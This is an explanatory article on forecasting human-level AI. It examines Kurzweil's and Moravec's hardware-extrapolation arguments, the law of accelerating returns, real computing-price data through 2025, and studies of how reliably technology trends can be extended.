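# Forecasting human-level AI from exponential trends and hierarchical theories of the brain

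## How a growth curve and a theory of the brain become a date

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the intellectual work people can do. Researchers have tried to predict when it will arrive since at least the 1960s. One well-known group of forecasts assumes that computing power grows exponentially and that the brain works by a method engineers can discover and copy. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has worked in AI since the early 1960s, made the most complete forecast of this kind. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and a merger of people with their machines, which he calls the singularity, by 2045.

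The reasoning has four steps:

1. The computing power that a fixed sum of money buys grows at a steady exponential rate.
2. The brain performs some finite number of computations per second.
3. The method the brain uses is simple enough to copy.
4. Human-level AI arrives when cheap hardware reaches the brain's number and engineers have the method in hand.

### Exponential growth and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Suppose $1,000 buys one unit of computing today and the amount doubles every two years. $1,000 will then buy 32 units in ten years, 1,024 in twenty and 32,768 in thirty. On an ordinary graph, the curve looks nearly flat for most of that time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor,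 the numbers form a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to later years.

An S-curve starts out looking exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The table gives the same example with and without a ceiling of 1,000 units, using the logistic curve, which is the standard S-curve.

| Years from now | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 |
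| 20 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 |

After ten years the two curves differ by about 3%, which is less than the error in most measurements of computer performance. After thirty years they differ by a factor of 34. Anyone who extends a trend from its early part is therefore guessing which curve it follows, because the early data barely distinguish them.

The most famous exponential trend in computing is Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, tracks a broader trend, price-performance, which is the computations per second that a fixed sum buys after inflation. He counts Moore's law as only the fifth in a series of technologies that have raised price-performance since the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census. Each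 technology follows its own S-curve, and on his account another takes over when one nears its ceiling, so the overall trend continues. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), which reprints a sceptical review the economist John Quiggin wrote in 2005, is therefore not quite right to treat Moore's law as the key to Kurzweil's whole case. The end of Moore's law would not refute the growth step, but a lasting slowdown in price-performance would, and this can be checked against what real machines have cost since 2001.

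### From a brain number to a year

Kurzweil (2001) estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) scaled up from an estimate of the retina's computing and got 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second. Kurzweil's figure is 200 times larger.

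This matters less than one might expect. Call the brain's number B, the computing that $1,000 buys today C, and the doubling time D. Then

years until cheap hardware matches the brain = D × log₂(B / C)

where the logarithm simply counts the doublings still needed. Kurzweil's fit to the twentieth-century data implies that $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000. His brain is some 8 million times faster, which is 23 doublings. He took computing to be doubling every year by then, and 23 years from 2000 is 2023, the date his essay gives for a brain's worth of computing at $1,000. Divide B by 200, to match Moravec, and the date moves by less than eight years.

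Kurzweil relies on this property when he writes that estimates off by orders of magnitude shift the prediction by relatively few years. He is right up to a point. If computing doubles every year, a hundredfold error about the brain moves the date by about seven years. But *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a 1992 workshop at which a minority of participants suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, so that the hardware of the day might fall ten orders of magnitude short. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings. An error in the doubling time also matters, because it multiplies the entire wait. If computing doubles every two years instead of every one, Kurzweil's 23 doublings end in 2046 instead of 2023.

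Moravec uses the $1,000 figure because he thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans. He estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain, but he saw no point in using a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for hire. This guess about spending makes the forecast date much later. A developer willing to pay a million dollars for a brain's worth of computing gets it ten doublings earlier than one who waits for the thousand-dollar machine.

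Estimates of the brain's computing power can draw on evidence from neuroscience about what neurons and their connections compute. They can also draw on comparisons with machines of known computing power that match people at some task. Moravec made such a check with the chess computer Deep Blue.

### Having the method in hand

Nobody in this literature thinks fast hardware is enough. Kurzweil calls it a "necessary but not sufficient condition" and proposes to reverse engineer the brain by scanning it in fine detail, working out what each region computes, and building the same algorithms into machines. He distinguishes this from copying a particular person's brain, which would require every connection and not just the general design. He argues that the general design must be fairly compact because the human genome, which specifies it, holds only about a billion bytes, most of them redundant.

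In 2001 Kurzweil described the brain as an intertwined collection of hundreds of specialised regions, each of which researchers would have to decode. By the time of his book *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he had a much simpler account of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that is central to perception, language and planning. He told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that the neocortex runs one algorithm throughout, in about 300 million similar pattern recognisers that form a hierarchy. If this is true, researchers would have to copy roughly one method instead of hundreds. Kurzweil acknowledged that this account ran against the spirit of much neuroscience.

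Moravec is similarly optimistic, but he does not rely on a theory of the cortex. He argues from the history of AI programs that their performance has improved at the same pace as researchers' computers. On this view, software tends to appear once the hardware can support it. Programs that could read most printed text, built largely by hand, appeared when widely available machines reached 10 MIPS. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared after machines passed 100 MIPS.

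Others doubted that the software would arrive on time. Vinge thought that writing it would probably involve many false starts, so machines would have to become substantially more powerful than the brain before any of them matched it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, went further and called software the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI, which made hardware extrapolation a poor guide to dates. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. If he was right about the bottleneck, the date when hardware reaches the brain's estimated computing power is at best the start of a wait of unknown length for the software. That wait could also start earlier, since good software might need much less computing than the brain uses. The relevant evidence is what neuroscientists have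 since learned about the cortex, how engineers built the AI systems that work, and how fast algorithms improve.

The final step is to take the later of the hardware date and the method date, since the forecast requires both. On Kurzweil's figures, the method sets the 2029 date because the hardware is ready earlier. In the 2001 essay, he predicted cheap hardware around 2023, complete maps of the brain during the 2020s, and, around 2030, the tiny robots he thought the most practical means of scanning it. Long Now's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005) summarises a talk from that year in which he expected that by 2030 scientists would have reverse-engineered the brain and $1,000 of computing would exceed its capacity a thousandfold.

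Kurzweil explained the date differently in an interview for Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). He said that he estimated that matching human beings would take about a trillion calculations per second, and read 2029 off the price-performance line. By his own numbers, one dollar already bought 135 billion, so eight dollars would have bought a trillion, and a trillion in total cannot be the figure that yields 2029. If he meant a trillion per dollar, the line had about three doublings to go, which does give a date in the late 2020s. That reading implies that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of a brain at 10^15 calculations per second, a twentieth of his 2001 estimate.

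The two explanations depend on different evidence. If the theory of the neocortex proved wrong, it would badly weaken a forecast that depends on learning the brain's method, but would barely affect one based on price-performance alone.

### Where the argument came from

Forecasts of machine intelligence have drawn on theories of the brain from the start. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but he thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human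 thought. He offered a theory adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons act together as units, and he expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

Moravec supplied the hardware curve. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that a personal computer would match human computing power in about forty years, and in the 1998 paper he predicted suitable machines in the 2020s. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" with his 1993 paper, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Relying largely on the hardware trend, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, goes through the same stages in the same order: the brain's processing power, the date when hardware matches it, and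 then ways of creating the software. It makes the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

Kurzweil developed this argument over five books. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) ended with the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) gave the 2029 date, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added 2045, *How to Create a Mind* (2012) set out the theory of the neocortex, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) reaffirmed the forecast. The detailed brain theory appeared thirteen years after the 2029 date, so Kurzweil cannot have derived the date from it. He added the theory later as a reason to think the software would be ready.

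### What Kurzweil predicts for 2029 and 2045

A machine could do most of the intellectual work people are paid for and still miss the standard in Kurzweil's 2029 forecast. He originally tied the forecast to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and to artificial general intelligence, by which he means a computer that can do anything a human can do. In an October 2024 interview, included in the transcript collection *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he said the machine must equal or beat any human, not just a typical one, at whatever that human does. In January 2026 he described it as expert in thousands of fields and able to combine insights across all of them. The standard in his 2001 essay also includes musical and artistic aptitude, moving about in the physical world and responding properly to emotion.

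Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 concerns people as much as machines. He expects that during the 2030s tiny robots in the bloodstream will link the neocortex to computers elsewhere, and that by 2045 the combination will have expanded human intelligence a millionfold. He borrows the word "singularity" from physics because he thinks nobody can say what such an expansion would be like, much as nobody can see into a black hole. His focus on merging people with machines also explains why he puts the singularity sixteen years after human-level AI, a gap that puzzles people who expect human-level machines to redesign themselves within months. When asked in 2024, Kurzweil said he did not foresee an intelligence explosion of that sort. He expects fast exponential growth with no sudden jump, whereas the explosion was central to I. J. Good's forecast.

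By his own account, when he first published the 2029 date, experts at a Stanford conference mostly agreed that human-level AI would come but thought it would take about a century. He has not changed the date since, although he said in 2024 that human-level AI would probably arrive sooner. itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report from September, reports that he stands by both 2029 and 2045.

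### Extending capability instead of hardware

Forecasters in the 2020s increasingly plot what AI systems can do and extend the trend to a level they regard as human. One such measure is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Kurzweil and Moravec had no such trend to extend in 1998 or 2001. They measured an input, computing power, and had to use the brain to estimate how much would be enough.

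Forecasting from a curve of measured capability requires no neuron count or theory of the cortex, and the curve reflects gains from both software and hardware. But the forecaster has to choose tests that represent human intellectual work in general and decide what score counts as human-level, because biology doesn't supply that threshold. The forecast also assumes that the trend will continue. Test results can depart from their trend, just as chip prices can, and they usually cover far fewer years than the century of machines on Kurzweil's chart.

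## The law of accelerating returns, and what hardware did

Kurzweil thinks the price of computing falls because people build each generation of technology with the tools of the one before, so better tools bring the next improvement sooner, whatever the particular invention. Kurzweil (2020), in *15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near*, gives the example of computer design. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now they design them on computers that fill in many of the details. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and applies it to biological evolution as well as to technology.

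The law is hard to check in its broadest form because nobody has a unit for technical progress in general. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. A steady doubling would give the twenty-first century nearly 15,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil, who expected the doubling to speed up, wrote 20,000. Computing is easier to check, because one can count calculations per second and look up what the machine cost. Kurzweil claimed that computing's price-performance grows as a double exponential, so the growth rate also grows exponentially and doubling times keep shrinking.

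### The model behind the claim

Kurzweil's model has three quantities. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and N is what people spend on computing. In the simplest version N stays constant. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to speed:

V = a·W

dW/dt = b·V

Here a and b are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which W grows. Putting the first equation into the second gives

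dW/dt = ab·W

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, like a bank balance at compound interest. The solution is W = W₀·e^(ab·t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. V grows at the same rate because it is proportional to W.

On a logarithmic chart this would be a straight line, but when Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, the points curved upward. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. He explains the bend by money. As computers improve, people spend more on them, so he lets N grow exponentially at a rate g. He also assumes that knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing people buy, which is N times V. With the constants collected into k, the equation becomes

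dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W

Dividing by W shows that knowledge grows at the rate k·e^(gt), which itself rises exponentially. Adding up that rate from the start to time t gives the natural logarithm of W/W₀, so

W = W₀·exp[(k/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)]

where exp[x] is another way of writing e^x. This is a true double exponential, with one exponential inside another.

The 2001 essay instead gives V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), where the C's are constants. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula simplifies to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). The exponent grows with the square of time, so the growth rate rises by the same amount every year. This is faster than exponential growth, but it is not a double exponential and does not solve Kurzweil's equation. He published a correct solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The error did not affect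 his forecasts, because he took the dates from a separate double exponential curve fitted to the data.

### Does knowledge grow in proportion to computing power?

Kurzweil assumes that the speed of computers is proportional to knowledge of how to build them. This knowledge has no unit, so he can make the assumption true by definition by measuring knowledge by the speed of the computers people can build. He calls the assumption conservative, arguing that separate innovations multiply one another's effects.

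But then the result depends entirely on the other assumption, that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing speed. If W is just another name for V, this means that computing speed grows in proportion to itself, which is the same as assuming exponential growth from the start.

Small changes to this assumption give very different futures. Suppose that knowledge, W, grows at the rate dW/dt = W^p. Growth is exponential only if p is 1. If p is 2, W reaches infinity at a finite date. If p is ½, W eventually grows only as the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. Kurzweil works through the case of p above 1 in his appendix, but not p below 1. He rejects p above 1 because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential fits the data so far.

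A sceptic would argue that chip designers need engineers, factories and physical experiments as well as faster computers, and that these don't speed up at the same rate as the computers. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay written for the twentieth anniversary of Kurzweil's 2005 book, adds that early steps in a technology tend to be easier, while later ones need ever more knowledge and resources. Progress accelerates only if capabilities grow faster than the difficulties, and Kurzweil's model has no term for the difficulties.

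In the model, the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to N, so doubling the world's spending on computing should halve the doubling time. The growth rate of Kurzweil's fitted curve rises by a factor of 3.4 per century. If spending drives this rise, spending must also have grown by a factor of 3.4 over the twentieth century, or 1.2% a year. It grew far more. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates that manufacturers made 6,700 mechanical calculators in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, before electronic computers existed. By 2005, Kurzweil put the resources going into computation at about a trillion dollars a year.

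The model would fit the curve if knowledge depended only weakly on spending. If spending grew by 12% a year, for instance, it would have to be raised to the power of about 0.1 in the equation, so that a thousandfold increase in spending only doubled the growth rate. That would mean that returns to spending diminish severely.

Kurzweil's second derivation leaves out spending. He argues that the value of a network of n users is proportional to n·log(n), adds a corresponding term to the growth of knowledge, and again gets a double exponential. But he chose the term after observing that the data appeared to follow such a curve. Neither derivation gives an independent reason to expect the bend to continue, so the case for it depends on the record of real machines.

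### The curve and its dates

Kurzweil's fit to the twentieth-century data is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For the year 2000 the power of 3.4 is exactly 1, so the right-hand side is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, and S is 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion. The table gives other years, with the doubling time at each point on the curve.

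| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 10.5 months |

The curve passes 2 × 10^16, Kurzweil's 2001 figure for the brain, in the last months of 2023. It also gives his other dates: a brain's worth of computing for one cent around 2037, and ten billion brains' worth for $1,000 around 2049. In the 2005 appendix he halved the brain figure to 10^16 and kept the date of 2023. Keeping the date is legitimate because the curve reaches the lower figure less than a year earlier.

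Kurzweil made a more cautious forecast elsewhere in the same book. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. The fitted curve reaches that level several years earlier, at the end of 2025.

Any test of the projection also depends on what counts as a calculation. Kurzweil specified that his figures from 2000 onwards assume the calculations a neural network performs at its connections. He expected these to dominate computing eventually and thought they cost at least 100 times less than calculations on the ordinary processors of the day. A fair test therefore uses chips built for neural networks rather than a laptop's main processor.

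### Computing prices up to 2006

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He measured speed on standard tasks, from adding figures to running modern test programs, and counted labour as well as equipment in the cost. He estimated that the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation had fallen by a factor of seven trillion since clerks worked by hand.

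The table converts his annual rates into doubling times and sets them beside those on Kurzweil's curve at the middle of each period.

| Period | Nordhaus's data | Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | no clear improvement | 4.1 years in 1900, 2.4 by 1945 |
| 1945–55 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–65 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–75 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
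| 1985–95 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The two accounts differ most before 1945. Kurzweil's curve shows computing getting cheaper from 1900 at an already increasing rate. Nordhaus finds almost no trend until a sharp break in the mid-1940s. His best statistical estimate for the break is 1944, though neighbouring years fit nearly as well. The difference may partly come from the choice of machines. Kurzweil plotted 49 famous ones, including the relay machine that British codebreakers used in the Second World War, whereas Nordhaus included many ordinary office devices.

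If Nordhaus is right, the slow early decades that give Kurzweil's chart much of its bend come from a different era and should not be plotted on the same curve. After 1945, doubling times lengthened for forty years and then shortened abruptly, rather than shrinking steadily.

Still, Kurzweil got the overall amount of progress about right. His curve has 38 doublings from 1945 to 2006, and Nordhaus's rates add up to 41. Computing had doubled about every year for the twenty years before 2005, so a reader then could reasonably have thought the projection was, if anything, a little cautious.

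### Slower growth since

The yearly doublings did not last. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computation has kept falling rapidly when new types of chip and cloud computing are included, but that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s. The slowdown looks much worse on a narrower measure, the amount of 32-bit arithmetic a dollar buys on the cheapest hardware. AI Impacts found that between 2011 and 2017 this grew at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every three to five. In the previous 25 years, a tenfold increase had taken about four years.

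The most recent estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It divides the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (with a statistical uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.3 years). It barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The pace is similar over a longer period. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 from 2016, which amounts to a little over five doublings in nine years.

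Epoch AI's data are also relevant to the model's link between spending and growth. Quarterly spending on the chips it tracks rose from $3.8 billion to $60 billion in under three years. Under Kurzweil's equation, a sixteenfold rise in all computing expenditure would cut a doubling time of 1.7 years to less than six weeks. AI chips account for only part of that expenditure, and new designs take years to reach buyers, but the price data show no sign of a response close to that size.

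### Number formats and prices

Comparing the 2023 projection with a real chip requires choosing which operations to count and which price to use, and these choices can change the result by more than a factor of ten.

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. A 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits, while an 8-bit format can represent at most 256 different values. Multiplying short numbers takes far less circuitry than multiplying long ones because there are fewer pairs of digits to multiply. Neural networks still work well when their numbers are rounded, so makers of AI chips have moved to shorter and shorter formats and added circuits that only multiply large blocks of these numbers.

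Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second in its general-purpose circuits and nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second in its specialised ones. It therefore delivers about thirty times as many operations per dollar at 8 bits as at 32. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts the 32-bit figure for graphics processing units (GPUs), the parallel chips on which most AI runs. It notes that training now typically uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic, so real performance may be higher than the chart shows.

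Prices are nearly as hard to measure. Epoch AI puts the 2023 price of an H100 at about $30,000 for the card alone. In another series, it divides the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, which adds the cost of the surrounding equipment. Neither price includes electricity. Google designs its own chips for neural networks, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Until recently it rented them out but did not sell them, so Epoch AI values them at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. This leaves out the profit margin that buyers of Nvidia chips pay, and makes TPUs look cheaper than they would be for an outside customer.

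### The 2023 projection against real chips

The table's figures for chips sold in 2025 come from Epoch AI's series, which counts bit-operations (operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each). Dividing by eight converts them to 8-bit equivalents.

| Hardware | Number format | Price basis | Operations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
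| Nvidia H100, 2023 | 32-bit | purchase | 2.2 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 4,800 times |
| Nvidia H100, 2023 | 8-bit | purchase | 6.6 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 160 times |
| Average AI chip sold, end of 2025 | 8-bit equivalent | mostly purchase | 1.8 × 10^14 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 570 times |
| Google TPU v6e, end of 2025 | 8-bit equivalent | Google's cost | 4.5 × 10^14 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 220 times |

Hardware falls short of Kurzweil's projection in every row of the table. The 32-bit comparison is unfair to him, given what he said about neural-network calculations, but the 8-bit comparisons are about as generous as the data allow, because they use manufacturers' peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach. His figures are in dollars of about 2000. Consumer prices have not quite doubled since then, so adjusting for inflation would reduce the shortfalls by less than half.

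Kurzweil's own data also fall below the curve. In an interview for Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, he gave the latest point on his chart, a Google computer, as 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, though he told Science Friday 135 billion. At 130 billion, $1,000 buys 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second, about one-eightieth of the 2001 curve's value for 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* puts the gap at two orders of magnitude. The curve reached 1.3 × 10^14 at the start of 2017, so the best machine Kurzweil could find in 2023 was six years behind schedule. The average AI chip sold at the end of 2025 was more than eight years behind. The lag grows because the curve doubles about twice as fast as the hardware.

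Whether $1,000 bought a brain's worth of computing in 2023 depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil now puts it at 10^14 calculations per second. By that estimate, the Google machine passed the mark on time. By his original estimate of 2 × 10^16, the average AI chip still needs nearly seven doublings, which would take until around 2037 at Epoch AI's pace. Kurzweil could therefore say that he met his date, but only because his lower estimate for the brain made up for slower progress in hardware.

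### What Kurzweil plots now

In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that his data on 49 machines curved upward on a logarithmic chart, writing, "I didn't get a straight line." *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) opens with a chart of the best price-performance achieved from 1939 to 2023, in constant 2023 dollars, and he describes its trend as a "roughly straight line". He notes that rougher figures for earlier devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s, but the new chart omits them, and so leaves out the slow early decades that caused much of the curve in the older chart.

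A straight line fits the new chart reasonably well. The reviewer who reported the lower brain estimate fitted one and found that price-performance doubled every 18.4 months over eighty years. Kurzweil writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he finished the book as it did in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, the rate he gives in the text. The old curve implied nearly 18 doublings over the same period, an improvement of about 220,000 times. Price-performance has grown slightly faster since 2005 than it did on average before, but much more slowly than he projected.

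Even the sixteen-month figure may overstate the underlying progress, because the kind of calculation changed. The last two machines on the chart are TPUs, whose prices Kurzweil had to estimate because customers could only rent them. *Halfway to the Singularity* identifies the final one as Google's TPU v5e. Its peak speed is about 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which at 130 billion operations per second per dollar implies a price of about $3,000. If Kurzweil used the 8-bit speed, he was comparing low-precision arithmetic on a specialised chip with ordinary arithmetic on a general-purpose chip from 2005.

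On the H100, the switch to shorter numbers accounts for a factor of thirty, or nearly five doublings. If it accounts for as much on the TPU, the remaining improvement is about eight and a half doublings in eighteen years, or one every 25 months. Epoch AI found the same doubling time, 2.1 years, in the price-performance of GPUs used for machine learning. Developers training neural networks get the full benefit of shorter numbers, but chip designers can halve their length only twice more, because they have already gone from 32 bits to 4 and two more halvings would leave a single bit.

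*Halfway to the Singularity* notes that Kurzweil's 2024 book still relies on the exponential growth of price-performance but no longer makes quantified predictions from it. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by around 2049. If the price-performance of the average AI chip keeps doubling every 1.7 years until then, $1,000 will buy about 2 × 10^18, roughly fifty million times less. The essay's guess that $1,000 will most likely buy between 10^15 and 10^16 by 2045 looks too low, because the doubling time would have to lengthen to more than three years, and Google's TPU v6e is already almost halfway to the bottom of that range.

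### When one technology stalls

Kurzweil responds to claims of a slowdown by describing progress in computing as a series of S-curves, one for each of five technologies, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. As one technology matures, he argues, pressure to replace it builds and research money flows towards a successor, which is usually in use somewhere by the time the old technology reaches its limit. In his example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes through the 1950s until they could no longer make them smaller and hold a vacuum. By then, transistors had an established market in portable radios.

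The dates in Nordhaus's study partly fit this picture. Transistor computers appear in his data from 1956 and vacuum-tube machines last until 1961, so the technologies overlap as Kurzweil says they should. But switching to a new technology does not guarantee steady progress. The slowest decade since the war, 1975 to 1985, came just after the first microprocessors, and Nordhaus could not explain it. The reviewer of Kurzweil's 2024 book saw a similar flat stretch on Kurzweil's new chart, from 1978 to 1988, and the trend took another five or six years to catch up.

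In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that once transistor features were only a few atoms wide, by 2019 at the latest, Moore's law would give way to a sixth paradigm, three-dimensional computing. His leading example was carbon nanotube circuits. He calculated that a cubic inch of them would be a million times more powerful than the human brain. In an essay from about the same time, which he reissued in 2020, he also predicted that within fifteen or twenty years computers would be massively parallel and based on biologically inspired models.

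Moore's law slowed but did not end when predicted. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 has about 15 billion transistors, and the H100 of 2022 has 80 billion on a piece of silicon a third larger, a doubling of the transistor count every two and a half years. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes the improvement in AI chips partly to rising transistor counts and better manufacturing, and partly to designs specialised for AI. Today's commercial AI chips are all made of silicon, not the predicted nanotubes. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place them beside the processor, but the processor is still essentially flat.

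In 2001, when most computers still did one thing at a time, Kurzweil correctly predicted that computing would become parallel and that neural-network calculations would take over. A modern GPU performs thousands of calculations at once, and most of the demand for such chips comes from neural networks. The forecast was a substantial success, even though he expected different hardware to make it possible.

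Parallel AI chips are less clearly a new paradigm in Kurzweil's sense. They are integrated circuits, his fifth paradigm, with transistors arranged for one kind of arithmetic. If they count as the sixth, almost any later improvement could count as a new paradigm, and the rule that one always takes over could never fail. The rule can only be tested by the growth rate. So far, price-performance has kept growing exponentially as Moore's law has slowed, as Kurzweil predicted, but the growth has not accelerated as he projected.

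A defender of the original curve could reply that a slowdown is expected late in a paradigm, and that computing fell behind the curve after 1975 but later caught up. The gap is now much larger. To rejoin the curve by 2030, hardware as cheap as Google's TPU v6e would have to double in price-performance about every four months, compared with every eleven months in the fastest decade Nordhaus measured.

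## When a past trend can be extended, and how far

Computing is only one technology, and people study it because it improved so fast, so its record is weak evidence of whether extending a trend line is a good way to forecast. Testing the method on many technologies gives better evidence.

### Testing forecasts on the past

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and industrial chemicals. They fitted a formula to the data up to some past year, forecast the later years, and compared the forecasts with what happened, a method called hindcasting.

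"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" compared six formulas for forecasting the cost of a technology. Under a generalised Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The other formulas use annual production, add a time lag, or combine several of these ideas. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the paper left it out of the final comparison.

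Moore's law and Wright's law forecast almost equally well because production also tends to grow exponentially. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, and cumulative production doubles every two years. Cost then falls by 20% every two years, which is consistent with Moore's law. If production slows so that the doubling takes four years, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall more slowly, while Moore's law predicts no change in the rate. The data contain few such cases. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, reports that when one law errs, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount.

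Computers improve unusually fast, but Nagy and colleagues found that other technologies also improve exponentially. This helps Kurzweil's case by making exponential improvement look normal, but it weakens his explanation. He attributes the exponential improvement in computing to computers helping to design better computers. Beer also gets cheaper exponentially, even though it plays no part in designing better breweries.

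The study also shows how quickly forecasts lose precision. Using data up to 2009, the authors forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030.

### How far off a straight line usually is

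Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They treat technological progress as a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

where μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock whose typical size (standard deviation) is K. A shock is permanent, because next year's change starts from wherever this year's ended.

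A forecaster who estimates μ from m years of data and looks τ years ahead faces two sources of error. The τ shocks still to come add a variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ is also uncertain, with a variance of K²/m, and this mistake repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes K²τ²/m. Together,

variance of the forecast error ≈ K²(τ + τ²/m)

With 20 years of data, a forecast 20 years ahead and K = 0.2, the bracket is 20 + 400/20 = 40 and the variance is 0.04 × 40 = 1.6. The typical error is the square root of this, about 1.26 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of 3.5. If the trend grows by 0.35 a year, the forecast date is typically off by 1.26/0.35, or 3.6 years. About a third of forecasts should miss by more than this.

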